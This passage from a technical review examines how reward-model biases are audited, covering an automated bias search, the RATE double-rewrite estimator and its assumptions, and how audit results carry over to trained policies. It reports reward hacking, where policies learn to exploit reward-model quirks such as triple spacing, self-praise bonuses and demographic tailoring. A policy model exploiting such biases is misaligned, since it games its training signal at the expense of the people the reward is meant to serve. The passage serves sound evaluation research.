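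Marginal replacement is now the more common choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes it as dominant in recent work, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that it is the default in recent releases of widely used software. Its popularity doesn't show that it suits every purpose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report.

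A perturbation audit resembles marginal replacement because the auditor changes one attribute and tries to keep the others fixed. Suppose a policy apologises whenever it refuses, and a reward model penalises refusals but not apologies. Deleting the apologies doesn't change the scores, so the audit correctly finds that apologies have no effect, even though the policy would never write a refusal without an apology.

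### Why rare responses can become common

A reward model's scores directly shape the policy's responses, so training can produce responses with combinations of attributes that hardly ever occurred before. By contrast, a loan model's scores may have little influence on what applicants are like.

An earlier example had a reward model that scored refusals 1 with an apology and 5 without. That difference never mattered for a policy that always apologised. But if the policy leaves out the apology in one refusal in 10,000, optimal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of leaving it out by *e*⁸, or about 3,000. About 23% of refusals would then have no apology. If the policy had left it out in one refusal in a million before training, the figure would be 0.3%.

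*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward models that score individual steps of reasoning, where a flawed step that scores too high can become disproportionately likely. Scores that are too low are less dangerous on rare text because they won't make bad behaviour more common, though they may stop a policy from learning good behaviour. The score of −11.43 that one reward model gave to a fragment of code is therefore harmless in training, but a bonus for rude refusals might do harm.

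Training cannot reach every kind of response. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves, for tasks where each response either succeeds or fails, that if the starting policy has no chance of success, neither does the optimal policy under a drift penalty. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but training also has to sample a response before its score can reinforce it. If a kind of response has a probability of one in 10 million and training samples a million responses, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The formula for the optimal policy can therefore overstate what a real training run will find.

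Best-of-N can make a kind of response at most N times as common, because at least one of the N drafts has to be of that kind.

### An automated search for biases

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They described 20 topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models write prompts on each. Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote responses for the reward model to score. Another language model read the scored responses and proposed attributes that were more common in those with high scores.

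A rewriter then added each attribute to sampled responses. The researchers measured the average change in score and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between the two versions. They counted an attribute as a bias if it raised the average score but won fewer than half of the comparisons. A language model wrote variations on the most promising attributes, and the cycle repeated for several rounds. The first proposals came from sampled responses, but the variations didn't have to, so the search could move towards text that no policy had written.

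For the final checks, they used rewriters from three developers: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. After correcting for the number of attributes tested and removing duplicates and harmless attributes by hand, they had 17 candidates from seven topics. On new prompts, ten of the 17 had statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters.

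Using several rewriters was worthwhile because agreement between them makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits caused a result. For prompts about TikTok ideas, long, dense bullet points appeared to raise the score by 6.37 in GPT-5 mini's edits, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 in the other two rewriters' edits, and the attribute failed the test. Agreement doesn't make the edited responses realistic, though, since all three rewriters can follow an instruction to write something strange.

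The researchers also measured seven formatting attributes on two sets of prompts. These are the average changes in score.

| Attribute added | 512 prompts from a broad mixture | 64 prompts asking for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamations | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Affirmative phrases | −0.48 | −0.86 |
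| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Lists made almost no difference to the score on the broad mixture, but on how-to guides they raised it by 2.30, enough to predict a preference for the list about 91% of the time. Lists are normal in how-to guides, so strange responses probably don't explain the difference. An audit can therefore mislead a developer even if every edit is realistic, because its prompts differ from those used in practice.

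The search found the bias towards triple spaces almost by accident, on prompts about politics. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to the proposal "minor spelling or typographical errors". Later rounds changed this to repeated words, then extra spacing, and finally triple spaces between words. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. On new political prompts, triple spaces raised it by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

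The effect varied by topic, from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive for 13 of the 20 topics and negative for the other seven, although two of the positive results were too small to distinguish from zero. The average across the 20 topics is only 0.07, so an audit that reported a single average would have missed the problem.

### A fault in use, a latent fault or a curiosity

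A reward model's mistake is a fault in use if it already affects which responses win. It is a latent fault if it would do so only after training made the relevant responses more common, and a curiosity if no plausible policy would write them.

Wang and colleagues checked how often each attribute appeared in sampled responses before any editing. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of them, so the bias involving triple spaces does not affect best-of-N sampling from policies like these, but other biases found in the same search do. For example, when told about a conspiracy theory, the language models assured users in 33% of responses that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism, and adding this reassurance raised the score by 0.24 to 1.05.

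An attribute that is rare in single responses can also be common in the sets of drafts used for best-of-N. On prompts about made-up events, 1.6% of responses included an unsourced quotation from a named official or agency, and adding one raised the score by 1.10 to 1.29. At that rate, a set of 64 independent drafts would contain at least one such quotation 64% of the time.

Triple spacing is a latent fault if training could lead a policy to use it, and otherwise a curiosity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the biases they report, because the text involved is so far from what it normally writes. They still consider these biases worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge during training.

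An auditor could begin by estimating how likely the policy is to use triple spaces. Sampling can miss low rates, because finding none in 250 responses rules out only rates above about 1%. If the auditor has access to the policy's probabilities, they can calculate the chance of a triple space at each gap between words. The first few gaps matter most, because language models tend to continue a pattern once it has started.

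The auditor should also test whether partial versions of the pattern raise the score. If a single extra space raises it a little, training can build up the pattern gradually, whereas if only a fully triple-spaced response scores higher, the policy has to produce the whole pattern by chance. The rise of 0.91 for "extra spacing" is weak evidence that partial versions raise the score, but nobody has measured the effect of one or two extra spaces.

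Training a policy would give the most direct evidence. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on a language-model judge's scores plus a bonus for one chosen behaviour. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. They suggest that the behaviours in the other two were too rare for the policy to discover in time, though they did not test this. Exploitation tended to start later when, early in training, the behaviour was less associated with good answers. On one dataset, it began after 116 steps when the bonus rewarded specific words, which were slightly associated with success, and after 478 steps when it rewarded self-praise, which was associated with failure.

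Triple spaces are very rare and have no obvious connection with good answers, so a model would probably be slow to start producing them during training. On current evidence, a reward model's sensitivity to them is at most a latent fault with a low chance of causing trouble. Developers don't need to find out whether it would, because they can easily remove redundant spaces before scoring, though code needs more care because its spaces can carry meaning.

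### Three aims of an audit

How realistic the test responses need to be depends on what the auditor is trying to do.

| Aim | What the test responses need | What the triple-space result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | A clean change in one attribute; the text can be unrealistic | Extra spaces raise the score on many topics and lower it on others |
| Predict scores in use | Prompts and responses like those in use, at similar rates | Very little, because none of the sampled responses had triple spaces |
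| Find exploitable weaknesses | A bad response that scores well and that a policy could learn to write | A possible weakness that still needs a test of whether training can reach it |

The argument against edited responses applies most directly when an audit aims to predict the scores a reward model will give in use. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues describe simply comparing natural responses that have an attribute with natural responses that lack it. They did not use this method because responses with the attribute may be too rare to sample. Other differences between the two groups also confound the comparison, which is acceptable for forecasting the scores of an unchanged policy but not for deciding which attribute to correct.

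The inputs can be less realistic when the auditor is describing the function, but the auditor still has to say which prompts and responses the description covers. The effect of lists was 0.02 on one set of prompts and 2.30 on another, and neither is the effect of lists in general.

An auditor looking for weaknesses can learn more from one extreme case than from an average, but a search that finds nothing is less informative. Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search by planting known biases in a reward model. That step was most likely to propose the right attribute when some sampled responses had it and others didn't. Biases towards very rare attributes are therefore the easiest to miss, and the later rounds of variation may or may not find them.

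## Side effects of rewriting and the double-rewrite correction

The two responses in a counterfactual pair should differ in only one attribute, but rewriters seldom achieve this. When a language model makes a response longer or friendlier, it also tends to fix the spelling and smooth the phrasing, so the change in score reflects all of these edits.

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to cancel such side effects by rewriting every response twice. Other auditors have adopted it, including Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), who used it to build the test pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

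### Changes nobody asked for

RATE uses GPT-4o as its rewriter and instructs it to change nothing except the target attribute, but GPT-4o also corrected typos and often answered questions that it was supposed to rewrite. In one sample, a chatbot said it didn't understand the phrase "task rabbit" and asked the user to explain. When told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o described the TaskRabbit service. The score from ArmoRM, an open reward model, rose from 0.077 to 0.108, a large change given that most scores in these samples lie between 0.04 and 0.20. Much of the rise probably came from answering the question rather than from the cheerful tone.

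Rewriting can shift the tone even when tone isn't the attribute under test. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, cites earlier evidence that model-written text tends to be more positive than human writing. It also raises the possibility of a rewrite turning an argument against something into an argument for it.

Some responses don't have a sensible version with the opposite attribute. In one example, a chatbot asked a user whether they wanted their folded clothes to be all the same size or perfectly square. GPT-4o rewrote the question to be positive and then negative, which turned the options into "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and tried to use only datasets where the attribute made sense for every response.

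### Three estimates of one effect

Let *W* be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) be versions of the same response with and without it. The average treatment effect for a reward model *R* is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\bigr]$$

where *X* is the prompt. An auditor can also average over only the responses that originally had the attribute, or only those that lacked it:

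$$\text{ATT}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1\bigr]$$

$$\text{ATU}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0\bigr]$$

The final letters of ATT and ATU stand for "treated" and "untreated", terms from medical trials. If the attribute is flattery, the ATT is the average drop in score from removing flattery from flattering responses, and the ATU is the average rise from adding flattery to plain ones. The two can differ a lot because flattering and plain responses may answer different prompts or differ in quality. The ATE is their average, weighted by the share of responses in each group.

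Nobody observes both versions of a natural response, so an auditor has to estimate the missing one. Reber and colleagues compare three methods.

| Estimate | For a response that has the attribute | For a response that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | No pairs: average score of all responses that have the attribute, minus the average of those that lack it | The same |
| Single rewrite | Original minus rewrite | Rewrite minus original |
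| Double rewrite (RATE) | Second rewrite minus first rewrite | First rewrite minus second rewrite |

RATE starts from a set of prompts and responses with labels for the attribute. The rewriter switches the attribute in each response and then, working from its own output, switches it back. The reward model scores both rewrites. Writing Re(*y*, *w*) for a rewrite of response *y* that gives the attribute the value *w*, the estimates for the two groups are

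$$\widehat{\text{ATT}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\bigl[R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1))-R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0))\bigr]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\bigl[R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))-R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0))\bigr]$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the groups. The estimated ATE is their weighted average. The scores of the original responses don't appear anywhere in these formulas. The method is cheap: rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

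A set of film reviews in which the reviews that begin with a vowel have added typos shows why the second rewrite helps. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars") but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The second rewrite restores the opening "It was great" but not the typos, and the score stays at −5.6.

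The single-rewrite effect of the opening vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which is really the penalty for typos. The double-rewrite effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The double-rewrite correction can work even when the rewriter doesn't remove every flaw. In another review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and both times left "aMny ealry reviewers" and dozens of other typos in place. ArmoRM scored the original 0.0520 and the two rewrites 0.0618 and 0.0620. The single-rewrite effect is about −0.010, while the double-rewrite effect is almost zero because both rewrites contain the same remaining typos.

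### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the attribute *W*, the features *Z* that rewriting never changes (such as topic and language), and the features *ξ* that it might change (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so *ξ* follows the same probability distribution whether the rewriter added the attribute or removed it. The rewriter can make different mistakes each time, as long as each mistake is equally likely in both directions.

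The second assumption is that the side effects simply add to the score:

$$R(x,y)=g(x,w,z)+h(x,\xi)$$

Here *g* is the part of the score that depends on the attribute and the fixed features, and *h* is the part that depends on the features that rewriting might change. Correcting typos, for example, then adds as many points to a flattering response as to a plain one.

The proof is short. For a response that originally had the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

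$$g(x,1,z)+\mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi)]-g(x,0,z)-\mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi)]$$

The expected contributions of *ξ* are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel and leave only the effect of the attribute. By the second assumption, that effect is the same for the original response with its typos. The same argument works in the other direction. If the scores are also bounded and the responses are an independent random sample containing both kinds, the estimates are unbiased and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the error. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are only sufficient, and that the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

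The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for attributes that involve content. One response listed five hit songs from the early 2000s and scored 0.102. When told to make this response unhelpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s", which scored 0.059. When told to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o promised songs that the user "might enjoy exploring" but named none, and the score was 0.068. The single-rewrite effect of helpfulness is 0.043 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.009. The single-rewrite estimate is probably more accurate here, because the second rewrite didn't restore the list and so didn't make the response helpful again.

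Other examples have the same problem. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples for the same attribute, seven of which started as helpful responses. In three of those seven, the version that GPT-4o had rewritten to be helpful scored lower than the version it had rewritten to be unhelpful. In one of the three, GPT-4o rewrote a summary of treatments for anxiety as "There are pills and talking", then rewrote that as a request for more details about pills. Eight examples can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that RATE underestimates the effect of helpfulness on this dataset.

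The two rewrites also start from different kinds of text, the first from a natural response and the second from GPT-4o's own output, so their side effects could differ even if the direction made no difference. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in succession. At the start, the model gave the original a low probability when predicting it from its paraphrase. After a few rounds, it could predict each version from the next nearly as easily as the next from that version, and the text mostly alternated between two similar forms. This suggests that the first rewrite of a human text changes it the most.

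Suppose the first rewrite adds polish that raises the score by 2 points, and the second adds polish that raises it by another 0.5. RATE removes the 2 points, but its estimate for responses that had the attribute is still 0.5 too high, because the second rewrite is more polished than the first. An auditor could test for this by rewriting a third time. The first and third rewrites have the same value of the attribute, so a consistent difference between their scores would mean that rewrites after the first were still changing the score through side effects.

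### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues ran the typo experiment on the open reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. As the share of misspelt words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates both showed a growing penalty for opening vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The test with a sentiment classifier gave a less dramatic result. Both rewriting methods estimated the effect of length to be near zero, but as long reviews became more likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative while RATE's did not change. One would expect this drift if rewriting slightly strengthens a review's sentiment, whether positive or negative.

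In a third test, Reber and colleagues studied helpfulness, an attribute expected to have a real effect. They estimated its effect on ArmoRM's scores using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and made the helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex as well. As they did so, the naive estimate rose, while the two rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's changing less than the other.

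These tests are good evidence that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data, but weaker evidence for its second assumption. In the typo test, there was little reason for an opening vowel to matter more in a clean review than in a misspelt one, and Reber and colleagues say they expected no such interaction. A harder test than any of these three would use an attribute whose true effect is known and depends on the quality of the writing.

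Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several top-performing reward models, using film reviews, answers from an online question forum and HelpSteer. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. For example, the developer NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several supposed biases in FsfairX, including length. According to RATE, the new model reduced the length bias less than it appears to in the naive comparison, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

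A forum answer about stretching shows how an apparent preference for length can come from better writing. The short original, which contains a broken link, scored 0.113. The longer rewrite scored 0.127, and the second rewrite, which is short but better written than the original, scored 0.138. Extra length appears to raise the score by 0.013 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original (the single-rewrite method), but to lower it by 0.011 when the two rewrites are compared (the double-rewrite method).

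The true effects for these reward models are unknown, so a gap between the two methods doesn't by itself show which is wrong. For length, RATE's smaller estimate is believable, since long natural answers are often better in other ways. For helpfulness, the rewriter may have caused some of the gap by discarding content it could not restore.

### The round-trip check

Rewriting a response twice returns the attribute to its original value, so if the rewriter changed nothing else, the twice-rewritten responses should score the same as the originals. Reber and colleagues checked this on the HH-RLHF data by rewriting the sentiment of each response twice and plotting ArmoRM's scores before and after. The distribution had clearly shifted, so an original and its rewrite differed in more than sentiment.

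The check also gives the exact size of RATE's correction, which is the double-rewrite effect minus the single-rewrite effect. For a response that had the attribute, the correction equals the second rewrite's score minus the original's score. In the typo example, this is −5.6 − (−7.6) = 2.0, which moves the estimate from −2.0 to 0. For a response that lacked the attribute, the correction is the original's score minus the second rewrite's score.

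These opposite signs can hide the problem. Suppose that the true effect of an attribute is 0.5 and that any rewrite adds 2 points through polish. The single-rewrite method gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for responses that had the attribute and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for those that lacked it. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel and the average is the correct 0.5. The double-rewrite correction therefore matters most when the original flaws are concentrated in one group, as the typos were, or when an audit rewrites in only one direction. For example, an audit that only adds the attribute would report 2.5. He and colleagues partly guard against this in RewardExplainer by testing removals as well as additions, because polish raises the measured effect of an addition but lowers that of a removal.

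Passing the round-trip check doesn't prove that the rewrites are good, because a rewriter that changes nothing passes perfectly. In one of the helpfulness examples, a retelling of the biblical story of the woman at the well scored 0.15391 as an original, as an "unhelpful" rewrite and as a "helpful" one, which suggests that GPT-4o hadn't changed it. The distributions can also match if rewriting raises some scores and lowers others. An auditor should therefore look at the change in each response's score as well as the overall distribution, and check separately that the first rewrite changed the attribute.

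Comparing the texts would detect changes that the reward model ignores. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compared documents before and after round trips to test 19 language models as editors. A model might split an accounting ledger into several files by category and then, in a separate session, merge them again. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8. The documents ran to thousands of words and the edits were much more complicated than a change of tone, so GPT-4o should do far better on a short response. But the gap between the two models suggests that a better rewriter could remove many of the side effects that RATE has to correct.

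### Whether the estimate applies to natural responses

RATE compares one rewritten response with another, so its estimate describes rewritten text. The proof shows that if the first assumption holds and the second doesn't, the double-rewrite estimate is still correct on average for responses with the rewriter's spelling, phrasing and formatting. The second assumption is needed to extend this result to the original responses, and it fails if the attribute's effect depends on how polished the text is.

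Suppose that a reward model gives these scores to four versions of one response.

| | Without a list | With a list | Effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough text | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Polished text | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The auditor starts with the rough version that has a list, which scores 2.2. The first rewrite removes the list and polishes the text, raising the score to 4.0. The second restores the list, raising it to 5.0. The single-rewrite estimate of the list's effect is 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8, which is wrong for both rough and polished text. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, and its estimate is 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. This is correct for polished text but five times the true effect of 0.2 for rough text. If half of a policy's responses were rough and half were polished, the average effect across them would be 0.6.

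The auditor can't detect the problem from the three scores available. If the rough version without a list had scored 1.2 instead of 2.0, the list would add 1.0 to the score in both rows and RATE would be exactly right. The auditor would still see 2.2, 4.0 and 5.0, because RATE never produces the rough version without a list. Adding more responses doesn't help, since that version is missing for all of them.

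How much this matters depends on the reference distribution. Film reviews and forum answers by people contain plenty of rough text, so the gap could be large for a reward model that grades human writing. Modern chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes, so if the auditor's original responses came from people or an older chatbot, the rewrites may be closer than the originals to what the current policy writes. They would still have GPT-4o's phrasing and formatting rather than the policy's, and they could contain oddities such as "frustratingly square" that neither model would normally produce.

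The missing version is sometimes easy to make without a language model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses fixed rules that remove one behaviour from a response, such as a concluding summary, repetition or a disclaimer, and keep the remaining text word for word. The rules were fairly accurate. None of the 10,907 rewrites that removed a summary also removed a line giving the answer, and 87% of the sentences removed as disclaimers were disclaimers. An auditor could delete the summary from a rough response and from a polished copy of it, then compare the two changes in score. If the changes are about equal over many responses, the effect of summaries probably doesn't depend on polish, and a RATE estimate for summaries should also hold for rough responses.

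Rule-based edits can remove only text that matches a simple pattern, so they work poorly for flattery or vagueness, and they can't add anything. Deleting a paragraph can also leave an abrupt ending that the policy would not have written.

### Reward models and the styles of particular language models

Polish is only one of the things that rewriting changes. A rewritten response also acquires the rewriter's style, and reward models are sensitive to style. Fein and colleagues measured this with the panel-relative likelihood described earlier. In symbols, the log-probability per byte of response *y* under model *m* is

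$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_t\log P_m(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

and its excess over the median for the panel of other models is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\underset{p\neq m}{\text{median}}\;s_p(y\mid x)$$

If Δ*s* is positive, the response is more probable under model *m* than under a typical model on the panel. Fein and colleagues calculated Δ*s* for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 unedited responses that 24 language models gave to real users' prompts. They calculated the Spearman correlation between Δ*s* and the score from each of five reward models. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

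The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, but they were stronger for some language models. Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correlated with higher scores from all five reward models (0.18 to 0.37), and resemblance to Gemma-2-9b correlated with lower scores from one (−0.23). Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that style resemblance accounts for about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% at correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

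Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may have learnt to favour familiar styles from their training data. But reward models don't simply favour the style of their own model family. The scores of one reward model built on Qwen3-8B correlated at 0.17 with resemblance to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at only 0.06 with resemblance to Qwen3-8B.

The responses varied in quality as well as style, so the experiment doesn't show that style caused the differences in score. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could arise partly because good answers tend to resemble what that model writes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style is entangled with content. They also needed each model's probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release in full, so they couldn't measure sensitivity to the style of GPT-4o, the rewriter in RATE.

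Even a weak correlation could distort a single-rewrite audit. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.2 with resemblance to the rewriter's style, and that the relationship is causal and roughly linear. A rewrite that increases the resemblance by one standard deviation would then raise the score by about 0.6 points, whichever attribute the auditor meant to change. RATE removes this bonus if it is the same for both rewrites. It doesn't remove an interaction, in which the attribute affects the score more or less in the rewriter's style than in the policy's, and the correlations can't show whether such interactions exist.

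### Using several rewriters

An audit can be repeated with different rewriters, as Wang and colleagues did with three in their search for biases, to check whether a result depends on one model's habits. Such habits are strong. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier can identify with very high accuracy which language model wrote a text. If three rewriters give effects of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the result is unlikely to come from one model's characteristic phrases.

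It doesn't help with habits that the rewriters share. In the example with rough and polished text, all three could produce an estimate near 1.0 because all three polish the text, although the effect on the rough originals is 0.2. The paraphrasing experiments suggest that shared habits are common. When Wang, Li and colleagues alternated between four language models instead of using one, the text still settled into the same kind of two-step cycle. It also became steadily more predictable to a single model, Llama-3-8B, even when other models had written it. They conclude that different models tend towards similar phrasing.

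The same rewriter should carry out both steps of a double rewrite. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.6 for one rewriter's style and 0.2 for another's. If the first rewriter removes the attribute and the second restores it, the estimate is 0.4 too low, because the two texts differ in style as well as in the attribute. Using different models for the two steps may also lose more of the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles while trying to preserve the full meaning, and the text drifted from the original faster when two or three models took turns than when one worked alone.

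The most useful rewriter may be the policy itself, because its edits are likely to be in the style that the reward model will score in use. Fein and colleagues did something similar to test for length bias. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems and then rewrite its correct solutions to be more verbose, which increased their average length from 171 words to 477. One recent reward model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. For an older reward model, the rate rose from 50% to 84%. The same model wrote every version, so a change of author can't explain these shifts. However, the rewriter was also told to add explanation and context, so the shifts measure the effect of those additions as well as of length. A small policy may also edit poorly, and its rewrites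 would then match the style but not the quality of what it writes from scratch.

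## Whether audit results hold for natural responses and trained policies

A direct test would compare an attribute's effect on edited pairs with its effect on a policy's unedited responses. Most of the experiments below test something slightly different, such as whether people judge edited and natural pairs alike, or whether a correction learned from edits also works on unedited drafts. Even a perfect measurement of an attribute's effect may not predict how a policy will behave after training.

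### People and reward models on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one, they had GPT-4o write responses to 100 questions and exaggerate the attribute. They used the double-rewrite correction, so both responses in every pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. The researchers compared these decisions with the preferences of four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data.

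On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. How often a model prefers the edited version is hard to interpret without human judgements of the same pairs, because a preference that people share can look like a serious bias.

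Similar overall rates also don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin toss.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated how strongly the difference in an attribute between two responses correlates with which response is preferred. On the edited pairs, the average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The human correlation on 2,500 natural pairs from the reward models' training data was about the same as on the edited pairs for length, vagueness and sycophancy. On the edited pairs, it was much higher for structure and lower for jargon. They suggest that people notice an attribute more when an edit has isolated it.

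Their analysis includes only these three correlations. It omits the reward model's correlation on natural pairs, which would show whether the audit's result carries over. Even that correlation would be hard to interpret on these pairs, because the reward models learned from them and would tend to reproduce their labels. A fair test needs natural pairs that the reward model has never seen.

Correlations also depend on how much the attribute varies, so they are hard to compare between edited and natural pairs. Suppose each unit of jargon adds 0.5 to the difference in score, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If jargon differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural pairs and 1 in edited pairs, their correlation with the score difference is 0.10 in natural pairs and 0.45 in edited pairs, even though jargon has the same effect per unit in both.

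Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They had GPT-4o add an attribute to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the originally chosen ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, which shows that the training did little harm elsewhere, but not that the reward models became less biased on natural responses. GPT-4o wrote the edits for both the training and the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to its style. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may not cover the full range of natural phrasing.

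### The same response under two prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) edited prompts without changing the responses. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs where this shouldn't affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a leading open reward model scored each response under both versions of its prompt. The researchers analysed only responses that contained none of the demographic words on their list.

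The reward model gave higher scores under the white and male prompts. The size of the increase depended on which prompt the response came from.

| Comparison | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the white prompt minus score under the black prompt | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Score under the male prompt minus score under the female prompt | +0.379 | +0.088 |

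All the responses came from one policy, and the prompts behind the two columns differed only in a demographic description. Still, the measured effect of race was more than twice as large in one column as in the other, and the effect of gender was more than four times as large. If such a small change in the population matters this much, an auditor shouldn't expect an exact effect size to carry over from rewritten responses to natural ones. The direction of the effect was the same in every case, though.

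Demir and colleagues split each result into two parts. For race, the average of the two figures, 0.24, is a general bonus for the white prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is the bonus a response gets when it is scored under the prompt it was written for. The corresponding figures for gender are 0.23 and 0.15.

The larger part has no effect on training. Demir and colleagues trained policies with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A bonus that every response to a prompt receives therefore cancels out. The smaller part doesn't cancel, because it makes responses tailored to the demographic description score higher than other responses to the same prompt. The average of 0.24 measures only the larger part, so an audit that reported it alone would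 have missed the harmful effect.

The policy learned to tailor its answers to the version of the prompt it was given. Before training, when the reward model judged responses under one version of a prompt, it gave nearly the same scores to those written for that version and those written for the other. After ordinary GRPO, it scored the responses written for that version clearly higher. Here, an audit on the policy's own responses correctly predicted the direction in which training would push it.

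The audit was less useful for predicting the size of the gap. In the audit, responses written for a prompt outscored those written for its counterpart by an average of 0.09 or 0.15 (the own-prompt bonus). After training, this lead was between 0.41 and 0.97, even with a method designed to stop the gap from growing. The comparison is rough because the later figures include responses with demographic words, which the researchers swapped before scoring. But it suggests that an audit of the starting policy can underestimate a bias that training then amplifies.

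### Corrections learned from edits and tested on unedited responses

If a correction learned from edited pairs also works on natural responses, the edits must have captured something that matters in both. Fein and colleagues tested this for length. They used their concise and verbose solutions to school mathematics problems, where the verbose ones were rewrites. For each reward model, they averaged the final internal representations of the verbose solutions and subtracted the average for the concise ones. This gave a direction *p*, scaled to length 1, that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the representation *h* of every new response before the model calculated its score:

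$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

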